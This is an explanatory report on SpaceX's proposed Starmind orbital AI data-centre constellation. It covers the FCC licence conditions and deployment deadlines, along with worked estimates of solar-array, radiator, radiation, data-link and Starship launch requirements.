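Lasers are a poor way to reach a satellite in trouble because they require accurate aim. A laser beam from a telescope 10 cm wide spreads to only a few tens of meters over a distance of 1,000 km. Each satellite therefore has to measure its own orientation to about a thousandth of a degree and predict where its partner will be. A satellite that has started to tumble, or whose computer has restarted after a fault, may be unable to do either. A 19 GHz radio beam from a dish 30 cm wide would be about 65 km across at the same distance. Smaller antennas cover even more of the sky. Their weak signals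 carry less data, but a command such as "turn toward the Sun" needs very little.

In SpaceX's design, commands reach Starmind through Starlink, so a fault in that relay could also cut off a satellite whose own lasers work. A radio lets engineers contact the satellite directly from the ground, even through clouds that would block a laser. They then have a chance to restart it, move it out of another object's way or bring it down while it still has propellant.

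The order does not allow SpaceX to use these frequencies for routine data, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Customers' data would travel through Starlink, under Starlink's own licences. The restriction also casts doubt on SpaceX's idea of using the backup radio to retrieve the last AI results from a failing satellite. SpaceX could argue that this use is not routine, but AI results are not telemetry.

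SpaceX must coordinate its use of the frequencies with current and future operators in the fixed-satellite service, the FCC's category for links between satellites and ground stations at fixed locations. The category includes Amazon Leo and much of Starlink's traffic. A new satellite system usually has to accommodate those already licensed, but Starmind will also have to accommodate systems that the FCC licenses later.

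If Starmind causes documented harmful interference, SpaceX must immediately switch off the transmissions responsible and keep them off until it has solved the problem. This could cut off contact with a satellite that had no other working link. SpaceX can reduce the risk by moving to another channel or ground station, which is probably one reason it wanted the full 500 MHz in each direction when status reports and commands need only a small part of that. Such conflicts should be rare while the fleet is small, but would become more likely with hundreds of thousands of satellites, especially if one software fault disabled the lasers on many of them at once.

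These terms largely answer the complaint that Starmind would take radio spectrum from its competitors.

### Four deadlines

The order sets deadlines for the first satellite, half the constellation and the full constellation. It also requires 100,000 working satellites by 25 November 2035. The table compares all four deadlines with the FCC's older rule, which SpaceX had asked the agency to waive.

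| By 25 November | Years after the licence | Satellites required by the older rule | Satellites required by the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 2033 | 7 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 2035 | 9 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 12 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 14 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The result is a compromise that favors SpaceX. The order requires SpaceX to deploy a tenth of the satellites within nine years, by which time the older rule would have required all of them. SpaceX has much less time for its second-generation Starlink satellites. When the FCC raised their number to 15,000 in January 2026, it required SpaceX to deploy half by 1 December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. These deadlines are six and nine years after the FCC first licensed that generation in December 2022, so SpaceX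 got no extra time for the satellites added in January.

A satellite counts toward a Starmind deadline only once it is operating in its assigned orbit, as GeekRadar explains, so a launch alone is not enough. But Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* describes the first satellite as due "to deploy by 2033", and Neenan similarly wrote of launching one unit. The difference hardly matters for the first deadline but matters more for the later ones, because a large satellite that starts low may take weeks or months to climb to its final altitude.

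Meeting the 2033 deadline would prove little about the constellation, so the first real test is the 2035 deadline. To meet that one, SpaceX would need about nine times as many working satellites as Starlink has today, each much larger than a Starlink satellite.

SpaceX could meet the 2035 deadline using only the two lower bands, which have room for nearly twice the required number of satellites. To meet the 2038 deadline, it will also need the upper bands, which it can use only if the Bureau approves its debris plan for them. That approval would have to come several years before 2038 to leave time for the launches.

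### What happens if SpaceX misses one?

SpaceX could in principle lose the licence if it missed a deadline, but the FCC has usually been milder. In earlier licences for large constellations, it warned that a company that missed a deadline might have its authorization cut to the number of satellites in use on that date. Under the same terms, SpaceX could keep operating its existing satellites but would lose the right to add more. If it had 60,000 satellites working in November 2035, for example, its maximum could fall from a million to 60,000.

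A company can also ask for more time. Amazon got an extension in June but lost its spectrum priority until 2028. The FCC could not impose the same penalty on SpaceX for missing a Starmind deadline, because Starmind has no priority to lose. The FCC's main option would be to reduce the number of satellites, and SpaceX could respond by applying for a new licence. The deadlines therefore put less pressure on SpaceX than they would on an operator with valuable spectrum rights.

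SpaceX also has no money at stake under the licence. Canales reports that the new rules require a surety bond only from systems licensed in a processing round, and Starmind was not. The bond under the old rules would have been at most $5 per authorized satellite.

The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working, but the deadlines are fixed dates. If SpaceX certified a satellite at the end of 2027, the licence would run until the end of 2042, two years after the constellation was due to be complete. If it waited until the last permitted day in 2033, the licence would run until 2048. Certifying early would mean renewing much sooner, although the FCC rarely refuses to renew the licence of a working system. SpaceX might also fly its first test satellites under a separate experimental licence and start the 15 years later.

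### Reports, shared data and astronomy

SpaceX must tell the FCC twice a year how many Starmind satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered the atmosphere and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. It already files similar reports on Starlink, which researchers use to track crowding in low Earth orbit. The Starmind reports will be the first regular evidence of how the satellites behave in orbit other than SpaceX's marketing and statements to investors, though SpaceX will still compile the figures itself.

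GeekRadar's list does not include the number of satellites that have failed and can no longer maneuver. Other operators need that number most, because failed satellites cannot move out of the way. Tracking data can give a partial count, since a satellite that stops correcting its orbit gradually sinks.

Reports every six months are also far too infrequent to prevent collisions, because operators need to know where each satellite is now and where it is about to go. According to a summary by the FCC (2026), its Space Modernization Order of 22 July 2026 requires satellite operators to share "space situational awareness data", meaning information about the positions and movements of objects in orbit. SpaceX had already offered to publish its satellites' predicted positions, and the new rule makes it harder for the company to withdraw that offer.

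GeekRadar's account of the order describes astronomers' objections but doesn't mention any limit on the satellites' brightness or any requirement to work with observatories. When the FCC licensed the second generation of Starlink in 2022, it required SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US telescopes, to reduce the effects on astronomy. For Starmind, the Bureau held that such effects were outside its authority.

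### The public interest

The Bureau based its public-interest finding on the project's possible benefits, including new investment and US leadership in AI. Carr said the decision "opens a bold new frontier for the computing infrastructure" that the country needs. But the Bureau did not consider how likely these benefits were, because it left commercial viability for SpaceX to judge.

This approach has some merit. The FCC has no special knowledge of what computing will cost in 2035, and a regulator that refused every project with doubtful economics would probably have refused some that succeeded. If Starmind fails, SpaceX and its investors will bear most of the financial loss. Other radio users will lose almost nothing, because SpaceX has no exclusive right to the frequencies.

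The reasoning works less well for orbits. If SpaceX deployed 100,000 satellites and then found that customers would not pay for them, other operators would still have to avoid those satellites until SpaceX brought them down. A project's chance of commercial success therefore affects people who have no stake in it, even if a regulator can't estimate that chance well. The Bureau has limited this risk considerably by restricting SpaceX for now to the lower bands, where abandoned satellites would not stay up for centuries.

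The July order also changed how the FCC judges the public interest. It set fixed tests, or "bright-line criteria", for when an application qualifies and described the "exceptional circumstances" in which the agency should look more closely. All three commissioners, Carr, Gomez and Trusty, approved the order. The aim is to make decisions faster and easier to predict. Fixed tests suit routine applications because the FCC has seen many similar systems and knows what usually goes wrong with them.

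Starmind is not routine. Nobody has operated a satellite of this kind or a constellation close to this size, so the application clearly called for a closer look, yet the Bureau's staff decided it in 14 pages without a vote of the commissioners. The Bureau could reply that it has approved only the easier part so far and will look more closely when it reviews the debris plan for the upper bands. That is a fair answer on debris, but the Bureau declined to consider the effects on the atmosphere and astronomy at any altitude.

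### Permissions SpaceX still needs

The Federal Aviation Administration, which must license every Starmind launch, also limits how often SpaceX may fly from each site. Canales calculates that US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. SpaceX says in its registration statement that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year". To get near that goal, it would need many more launch approvals and probably more launch sites.

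Ground stations need separate licences. SpaceX plans to use existing Starlink stations, but it will probably have to ask the FCC to add Starmind to the list of satellites those stations may contact. Stations in other countries need permission from the governments there, because an FCC licence has no force outside US jurisdiction.

SpaceX can also return to the FCC for different terms. In its July order, the agency asked for comments on a new system of experimental space licences, which might let companies test orbital computers without applying for a whole constellation. If SpaceX's plans succeed, the more important limit will be the cap of one million satellites. Adding 100 gigawatts a year, the company's target, would take about 833,000 satellites annually at 120 kilowatts each. At that rate, SpaceX would use up the licence in a little over 14 months, so it would need permission for a larger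 constellation, or more powerful satellites, soon after reaching its target.

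## How would the satellites get power, shed heat and survive radiation?

A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing needs about 400 square meters of solar panels and 80 to 90 square meters of radiator. Current technology can provide both. Making them light enough to launch in large numbers is harder, and so is keeping the cooling system running for years when nobody can repair it. Tests on Google's chips suggest that radiation is manageable, but SpaceX plans to fly different chips.

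### The AI1 design

When SpaceX presented AI1 in June 2026, it rated the solar panels at 150 kilowatts, equal to the computers' peak demand (Quartz, 2026). On 16 July Musk raised the average power to about 160 kilowatts and the peak to about 250, with batteries supplying part of the peak, according to a blog post by the vendor Basenor, *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026). The extra power lets each satellite carry a complete Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's cabinet-sized computer with 72 GPUs. In August NVIDIA (2026) confirmed that SpaceX would base the first satellites on an adapted version of the NVL72. By October Musk was claiming more than 250 kilowatts for the solar arrays alone, about 20% more than the International Space Station's (Jin, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, 2026).

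| | June–July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 70 m | Over 75 m |
| Average power | 120 kW | 160–210 kW |
| Peak power | 150 kW | About 250 kW |
| Solar arrays | 150 kW | Over 250 kW |
| Radiator | 110 m² | Not stated |

SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists the smaller design. A million satellites of that design would supply 120 gigawatts, compared with 160 to 210 gigawatts for a million of the larger one.

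The page does not give the satellite's mass, but other figures suggest 2 to 3 metric tons. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton, or 2.1 tons for the 150-kilowatt design. Its May letter to the FCC used a 3,000 kg satellite to calculate collision risks. Jin's article mentions estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per Starship flight, and dividing a payload of about 100 tons among them gives 2 to 3.3 tons each. This is very light for what the satellite has to carry. Nvidia's earlier GB200 NVL72 cabinet, built for use on the ground, weighs about 1.4 tons alone, so SpaceX and Nvidia will probably have to remove much of the frame and casing.

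The page also omits the satellites' design life, radiator temperature, coolant and laser link speed. TechSpot considers ammonia a more likely coolant than water. Five years is a reasonable assumption for the design life, because Google used that figure in its radiation estimates and Scientific American reported that orbital data centers would need new chips every five to six years.

AI1 would have to shed about 120 kilowatts of heat, far more than any Starlink satellite. But it does not need the same large antennas, which is why SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl described it as simpler than a Starlink satellite, according to TechSpot.

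### How large are the solar arrays?

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun. Solar cells that convert 20% of this to electricity would produce 272 watts per square meter, so a satellite would need 367 square meters of them to generate 100 kilowatts.

Real arrays do somewhat worse, because they have gaps between the cells and lose output as they heat up. SpaceX's figure for AI1 is 250 watts per square meter, or 18% of the sunlight. At that rate, generating 100 kilowatts takes 400 square meters, nearly the area of a basketball court. The expensive multilayer cells on many other spacecraft convert about 30%, which would cut the area to 245 square meters.

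The June version of AI1 would need 600 square meters of panels to generate 150 kilowatts, and that area fits easily within the published dimensions. The October version would generate 250 kilowatts. At the same output per square meter, it would need 1,000 square meters of panels, two thirds more, but its wingspan is only about 7% greater. SpaceX must therefore have made the wings much deeper, which would add mass, or chosen much better cells, which would add cost.

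These areas assume constant sunlight, which the satellites in 30-degree orbits would not have. At about 700 km, they could spend 35 minutes of each 99-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. Running 100 kilowatts of computing for 35 minutes takes 58 kilowatt-hours. The battery would have to supply this about 27,000 times in five years, and batteries last that long only if each discharge is shallow. If the satellite used 40% of the charge each time, it would need a battery of about 146 kilowatt-hours, weighing roughly a ton. It would also need solar arrays more than 50% larger, to recharge the battery while powering the chips. SpaceX could avoid most of this mass by switching the chips off in the shadow, but they would then lose more than a third of their working time.

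### How large is the radiator?

The satellite has to radiate away nearly all the power its chips use, and the heat that a radiator sheds depends on its temperature:

Heat per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero; 330 K is 57 °C. At that temperature and an emissivity of 0.9, each side of a flat panel sheds 605 watts per square meter. The two sides together shed 1,210 watts per square meter, so shedding 100 kilowatts takes 83 square meters of panel.

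Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a slightly cooler radiator has to be much larger.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per side | Panel area for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 7 °C (280 K) | 314 W/m² | 159 m² |
| 27 °C (300 K) | 413 W/m² | 121 m² |
| 57 °C (330 K) | 605 W/m² | 83 m² |
| 77 °C (350 K) | 766 W/m² | 65 m² |

The panel also absorbs infrared heat from the Earth, roughly 50 watts per square meter on each side if it stands upright at 600 km. This raises the area needed at 57 °C from 83 to about 91 square meters. Sunlight would add far more heat, but a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can keep its radiator edge-on to the Sun. If one side faced the Sun, the radiator would need about 120 square meters, even with a white coating that absorbed only a fifth of the light.

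SpaceX's AI1 satellite has 110 square meters of liquid radiators, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. That figure could be the area of the panels or the combined area of both faces. If it is the area of the panels, then by the same calculation they would shed 120 kilowatts at an average of 56 °C. That temperature is suitable for the chips, since Nvidia designs the Vera Rubin cabinets for cooling water that enters at up to 45 °C and leaves hotter. If the figure counts both faces, the radiators would have to run at about 114 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips. SpaceX therefore probably means the area of the panels, and its June design is consistent with the physics.

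The same radiator would not be enough for the October design. Its 110 square meters of panels would have to average 78 °C to shed 160 kilowatts, and about 102 °C to shed 210 kilowatts. SpaceX will need a larger radiator than the one it has described, or chips that tolerate much hotter coolant.

### Is cooling in space free, or impossible?

SpaceX's *Starmind* page promises "superior cooling" because "heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space". Several physicists have argued nearly the opposite. An Associated Press story on the FCC's decision compared the vacuum of space to a thermos. In the same story, Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, called the constellation "a fantasy" and pointed to "basic physical limits" on radiating heat. The physics blog nanoscale views made the same objection in February in *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), explaining that a vacuum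 is an excellent insulator, so a satellite cannot use the air or water that cools computers on the ground. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the company Rendezvous Robotics, described the computers as "little volcanoes of servers", according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026).

Because space is cold, a radiator absorbs very little heat from the empty sky, but its size and temperature still limit how fast it can shed heat. SpaceX would have to build, launch and unfold at least 80 square meters of radiator for every 100 kilowatts. The company claims that its satellites would cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. That is plausible compared with a data center that uses chillers, because a radiator needs power only for its pumps.

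A thermos holds heat partly because of its vacuum and partly because its walls are silvered, and silver radiates very little heat. At 57 °C, a silvered surface with an emissivity of 0.03 would shed only 20 watts per square meter, while the coating engineers choose for a radiator sheds 605, so comparing a satellite to a thermos is misleading. The radiator in the 100-kilowatt example is also less than a quarter of the size of the solar array, so a satellite large enough to power its chips could probably cool them too.

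Some engineers have replied to the physicists that small satellites each need only a modest radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), for example, proposes computing units that each shed about 2 kilowatts through a 2-by-3-meter radiator weighing 5 kg. Dividing the computers among many satellites makes each radiator easier to fold and shortens the distance heat must travel, but it does not reduce the total radiator area. Shedding 100 kilowatts would take 50 of those units, with 300 square meters of radiator. Becker accepted that many smaller satellites might carry the necessary material between them, but expected this to be expensive and difficult.

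The reply also applies poorly to AI1, which is small only compared with a ground data center. The space station's main cooling system can shed 70 kilowatts over 422 square meters, according to Tom's Hardware. AI1 would shed 120 kilowatts from a quarter of that area. Part of the difference is due to temperature, because the station's radiators run close to freezing. The panels' faces may also be counted differently in the two areas. Even so, each satellite would carry a more powerful cooling system than the station's.

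### Why the cooling system is still hard to build

Mass is a bigger problem than area. The station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* by the research organization Forethought, so radiators of that type would weigh 7.7 tons for 100 kilowatts, more than twice the estimated mass of a whole AI1. Forethought considers cooling easier to solve than people commonly assume. It estimates that light carbon-fiber panels could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the mass to 280 to 590 kg. Prototype panels have shown that the material conducts heat well enough, but nobody has deployed a radiator with that performance at the size an orbital data center needs. The tether proposal assumes 400 watts per kilogram, which is above Forethought's range.

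SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton works out to about 14 kg of satellite per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* (2026) concludes that megawatt-class satellites tend to need tens of kilograms per kilowatt, even under optimistic assumptions. AI1's power is well below a megawatt and its structure can be lighter, so SpaceX's figure may be achievable, but the design has little room to gain weight.

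Coolant must also carry the heat through pipes from the chips to radiator panels many meters away. Each GPU produces about a kilowatt or more on a piece of silicon a few centimeters across. The temperature drops at each step, so the radiator is always cooler than the chip. Engineers can't shrink the radiator just by running it hotter, because the chip would overheat first. Hotter chips also waste more power and make more errors.

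To carry away 100 kilowatts of heat, water that warms by 20 °C as it passes the chips has to flow at about 1.2 kg per second. Pumping it might take half a kilowatt, only about 0.5% of that. Halving the temperature rise would keep the radiator closer to the chips' temperature, but it would double the flow and could multiply the pumping power by about eight.

The pipes and pumps are also the parts most likely to disable a whole satellite. A grain of debris could pierce a coolant tube and let the fluid escape. SpaceX's design has shielding and redundant pumped loops, according to Notebookcheck, so one leak or failed pump should not stop the computers completely. SpaceX has not said how much computing a satellite could still do with one loop out of action.

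*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to avoid most of the plumbing that carries heat from the chips to a radiator. It spreads the chips across the back of the solar array and uses the same panel as the radiator, so the heat travels only a short distance. But chips spread over a large array are harder to connect than the 72 GPUs in one cabinet, which exchange data through very short cables. SpaceX has chosen to keep its chips together in a cabinet and carry their heat to the radiator.

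*The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) summarizes a paper by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who thinks that companies are relying on back-of-the-envelope calculations and that the technology will take a long time. Simple calculations like the ones above can show that a design obeys the laws of physics, but they don't show how often a pump will fail or whether a large radiator will unfold correctly, and these questions will decide whether the satellites are worth building.

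### What radiation does to chips

Fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field hit satellites in low Earth orbit, as do particles from the Sun and from outside the solar system. These particles harm electronics in two ways.

A single particle of radiation can leave a trail of electric charge in a chip and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This usually doesn't damage the chip, but it makes the data wrong. The consequences depend on which bit flips. An AI model is made up of billions of numbers, and flipping the last bit of one has almost no effect, but flipping a bit that sets the number's size can make it enormous. A flip in the software that controls the chip may crash the computer.

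Radiation also damages chips slowly, over years. It leaves charge trapped in the insulating layers of transistors, and this charge makes the transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage until the chip stops working. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

Chipmakers can harden chips against radiation, and Starlink satellites already use some hardened chips. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules this out for affordable AI computing, because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. TechSpot reports that SpaceX intends to start with Nvidia's chips and move later to radiation-hardened ones from Terafab, its manufacturing project with Tesla. If Terafab could harden a chip without giving up much performance, it would remove one of the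 design's main compromises, but the first satellites would still depend on Nvidia's chips working in orbit.

### Google's radiation test

The most detailed public radiation test of an AI chip for use in space comes from Google's Project Suncatcher paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). Google's researchers put a TPU, with its memory and heatsinks, in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis, and ran AI software on it while varying the dose rate from about 2 to 1,000 rads per minute.

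A chip in Suncatcher's orbit would receive an estimated dose of about 150 rads a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rads in five years. In tests, the memory began to behave irregularly only after 2,000 rads, and one chip took 15,000 rads without permanent failure from the accumulated dose. Cumulative radiation damage therefore looks like a minor problem for this chip over a five-year mission.

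Bit errors were a bigger problem. Hits on the processor's logic and internal memory mostly caused silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no warning. Some errors in the larger memory stacks were too extensive for the built-in correction to repair, and these stopped the test. The whole system crashed about once per 5,000 rads per chip.

At 150 rads a year, that is one crash per chip every 33 years. A satellite with 72 chips of the same sensitivity would crash about twice a year, which is easy to tolerate if the satellite can restart itself. A million such satellites would have about 6,000 crashes a day, so the restarts would have to be automatic and almost always succeed. A satellite that failed to restart could be left doing no useful work.

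These numbers apply only roughly to Starmind. Nvidia's GPUs may be more or less sensitive to radiation than Google's TPUs. A proton beam also doesn't reproduce the heavier particles in cosmic rays, which are rarer but can do more damage. Starmind's upper bands, at 946 to 1,002 km, receive considerably more radiation than Suncatcher's orbit at 650 km. The shielding is also heavy. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing a full-size cabinet would take more than 200 kg, about a tenth of the mass of a 2-ton satellite.

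Operators can use software to manage the errors that radiation causes. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends memory that corrects its own errors, regular checks that stop errors from accumulating, saved copies of work in progress, and tests of whether an output is plausible. The satellite can also run critical calculations twice and compare the results. Running every calculation twice would halve the computing capacity SpaceX could sell, so duplication makes sense mainly for the software that controls the satellite. A rare wrong word in a chatbot's answer does little harm, but an undetected error while training a model can spread to later steps and spoil days of work.

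There is still little flight experience with AI chips. *Space-CIM* (2026) counts Starcloud's small training run on an Nvidia GPU in orbit as a milestone for the field. The run showed that such a chip can work in space, but not how often it would fail. Google's prototype can provide good data on heat and common memory errors, but it is too small to confirm the crash rate estimated from the beam test. If that estimate is accurate, the prototype's four TPUs together have only about a one-in-eight chance of a radiation crash in the planned year of study, even if they run continuously.

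### Failure without repair

AI chips fail fairly often even on the ground. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a satellite with 72 GPUs would have six or seven of these faults a year. Many disappear after a restart, but some require a technician to replace the part.

In orbit, the satellite can only switch off a faulty chip and continue with the rest. If 5% of its GPUs failed permanently each year, it would have 77% of them left after five years. Its computing capacity could fall further, because the AI model would have to fit in the remaining chips' memory. SpaceX can plan for this by including spare capacity, but some of the chips it launches would then do no work at first.

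Repair in orbit is possible in principle, but astronauts could not service a million satellites. In 2010, they needed three spacewalks to replace one failed ammonia pump on the space station, which had lost half of its cooling. Tomaswick (2026), in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, reports that Turyshev published a second study in August, on maintaining such hardware. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which appears to be that study, finds that maintenance could extend the useful life of large orbital data centers but would not reduce the radiator area they need, their mass per kilowatt or the limits on traffic to the ground.

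Discarding and replacing whole satellites probably suits Starmind better. A 2-ton satellite costs little to abandon compared with a megawatt station, and its chips will be outdated after five or six years anyway. This approach works only if most satellites survive until then. A design flaw shared by every satellite would be far more serious than scattered failures, so SpaceX has good reason to fly a small number first.

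### How much data can the lasers carry?

Text needs very little communication capacity. If a satellite produced a million tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) per second, at about 4 bytes each, it would need to send about 32 megabits per second. Starlink's existing lasers carry up to 200 gigabits per second, about 6,000 times as much. At that speed, sending a satellite a new AI model of a trillion bytes would take 40 seconds.

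The full constellation is much better suited to text, code and other compact results than to video. If each satellite generated 10,000 video streams of 5 megabits per second, it would send out 50 gigabits per second, which one laser could carry. But a million satellites would produce 50 million gigabits per second, all of which would have to reach the ground through Starlink's radio links. SpaceX is designing its next Starlink satellites to send down about 1,000 gigabits per second each, so even 15,000 of them could carry less than a third of that traffic.

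Training across many satellites needs far faster links, so Google's Suncatcher paper describes a design in which neighboring satellites fly only about 100 to 200 meters apart. Beyond the first few kilometers, a laser link ten times as long delivers about a hundredth of the light to the same telescope, which requires a lower data rate or a larger telescope.

### How long would an answer take to arrive?

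Light covers 600 km in 2 milliseconds, so a satellite directly overhead adds almost no delay. But the satellites in dawn-dusk orbits follow the line between day and night, so they are rarely overhead in the middle of the day. For a user on the equator at noon, the nearest one is a quarter of the way around the world, about 11,000 km along the chain of laser links. The signal would take about 37 milliseconds each way. At 40 degrees north, the latitude of Philadelphia and Madrid, the round trip at noon would take about 41 milliseconds around the equinoxes. Relays through Starlink would add a little to these times.

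Chatbot users would hardly notice such delays, but they add up when a program makes hundreds of short requests, each waiting for the previous result. SpaceX could reduce the delays in the tropics by sending midday requests to the satellites in 30-degree orbits, which pass overhead there in full sunlight.

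## Could SpaceX build and launch a million satellites by 2040?

SpaceX probably could not build and launch a million satellites by 2040. It would need 3,000 to 10,000 Starship flights a year at the end of the 2030s, and Starship made four in the first eleven months of 2026. A smaller fleet is much more plausible. If Starship's flight rate grew as fast as that of Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, and Starship carried only Starmind satellites, SpaceX could have roughly 50,000 to 160,000 of them working at the end of 2040.

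### How many satellites a year?

If SpaceX only just meets each deadline in the licence, it must add 50,000 satellites a year from November 2033 to November 2035 and about 133,000 a year for the next three years. In the last two years it must add 250,000 a year, or about 685 a day.

SpaceX must also replace satellites that wear out. It has not published a design life, but if each satellite lasted five years, a complete constellation would need 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day. A ten-year life would halve that, though the chips would be long out of date by the end.

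SpaceX would have to start replacing satellites before the constellation was complete. The 100,000 satellites it needs for the 2035 deadline would wear out between 2038 and 2040, which raises the requirement in those two years to 300,000 a year. If satellites last five years, a million can be working in November 2040 only if SpaceX launches them all after November 2035, at an average of 200,000 a year. Starting early would therefore not avoid the rush, but would mainly give SpaceX more time to build factories and launch pads.

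### How many launches?

SpaceX designed the current version of Starship, V3, to carry 100 metric tons to orbit and return both of its stages for reuse. Later versions should carry twice as much, according to the registration statement for SpaceX's share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If each satellite weighs 2 to 3.3 tons, V3 could carry 30 to 50 per flight, and a Starship with a 200-ton capacity could carry 100 of the lightest.

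| Period (from November) | Satellites launched per year | Flights per year, 100 satellites each | Flights per year, 30 satellites each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033–2035 | 50,000 | 500 | 1,670 |
| 2035–2038 | 133,000 | 1,330 | 4,440 |
| 2038–2040 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| After 2040, replacements only | 200,000 | 2,000 | 6,670 |

Each flight may carry closer to 30 satellites than 100, because the satellite seems to be getting heavier. *SpaceX y el millón de satélites Starmind que no verán nuestros ojos* (Wicho, 2026) gives the satellite's dimensions as 75 by 30 m and its mass as unknown. The design SpaceX showed in the summer measured 70 by 20 m. The rectangle around the satellite has grown by about 60% and the power of its solar arrays by about two thirds, so most of the extra power probably comes from extra panels.

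Volume also limits each launch. Starship has roughly 1,000 cubic meters of cargo space, so to fit 50 satellites, each would have to fold into 20 cubic meters, well under the volume of a small shipping container. Starship also carries less mass to a sun-synchronous orbit, where about half of the constellation would fly, because a rocket heading over the poles gains no speed from the Earth's eastward rotation.

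In the two busiest years, SpaceX would have to launch 600,000 to 900,000 tons a year. The whole world now launches about 3,000 tons a year, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026). SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in total by March 2026, and in those two years it would have to launch that much every three to five days.

SpaceX's own goal is still higher, at 100 gigawatts of new orbital computing a year. Eka reports that this would require launching about a million tons annually, assuming the satellites deliver 100 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, which would raise the total to 1.4 million tons. Eka gives the target date as the late 2020s. If that is right, SpaceX would have about three years to go from a handful of test flights to roughly 10,000 flights a year.

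### What Starship could do by late 2026

Starship V3 first flew in May 2026, on Starship's 12th test flight. Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, the next generation of SpaceX's broadband satellites. Flight 15 took off on 13 November and released another 26, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported. The upper stage returned after about 22 and a half hours, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it for the first time. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico.

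SpaceX planned to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest, again with 26 Starlink satellites, according to 林 (2026), *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. SpaceX expects one Starship to eventually carry up to 60 of these satellites. If 60 fit within the 100-ton limit, each weighs at most 1.7 tons, so the first two loads weighed no more than about 43 tons each. Starship can deliver useful cargo, but it has not yet carried a full payload.

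Rapid reuse is further away. SpaceX has flown older Starship boosters twice, but the ship that the tower caught in November was the first SpaceX had recovered that might be able to fly again. The company was still using a new rocket for each flight. Flight 14 used Booster 21 and Ship 41, according to NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule*, and SpaceX prepared Booster 23 and Ship 43 for Flight 16.

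The ships limit the flight rate more than the boosters do. A booster returns within minutes, but a ship has to wait in orbit until the Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its path, which can take most of a day. Engineers then have to inspect, refuel and reload it. If each ship flew once a week, SpaceX would need about 60 ships for 3,000 flights a year and about 190 for 10,000. If each flew once a month, it would need 250 ships for the lower rate and more than 800 for the higher one. SpaceX's experience with Falcon 9 only partly applies, because the company has reused one of the rocket's boosters 34 times but throws away the upper stage on every launch, as Scientific American noted.

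### Launch sites

US authorities have approved or cleared roughly 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Starbase in Texas and 120 from two pads in Florida. At 30 to 100 satellites per flight, those launches could carry 4,350 to 14,500 satellites a year. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX could keep at most 72,500 in service, even if it used every launch for Starmind and put 100 on each. It would miss the 2035 deadline under the present limits.

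Regulators can raise those limits. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration raised SpaceX's limit at Starbase from five launches a year to 25. But SpaceX would need to launch eight to 27 times a day in the last two years before the 2040 deadline, and both the booster and the ship have to fly back after every launch. The agency closes airspace around launches and landings, so at that rate airlines would face closures at all hours. SpaceX wants each pad to support several launches a day. At three a day, it would need ten pads for 10,000 flights a year, plus spares for maintenance and accidents.

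### Can factories supply the satellites?

SpaceX launched more than 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. The Starlink fleet grew from about 9,600 at the end of March 2026 to about 11,000 in late November, a net gain of roughly six satellites a day. SpaceX built more than that, because it also retired old satellites. To meet the 2035 deadline, it would need to build 137 Starmind satellites a day, and to meet the 2040 deadline, about 820 a day. Each would be several times as heavy as most Starlink satellites now in orbit.

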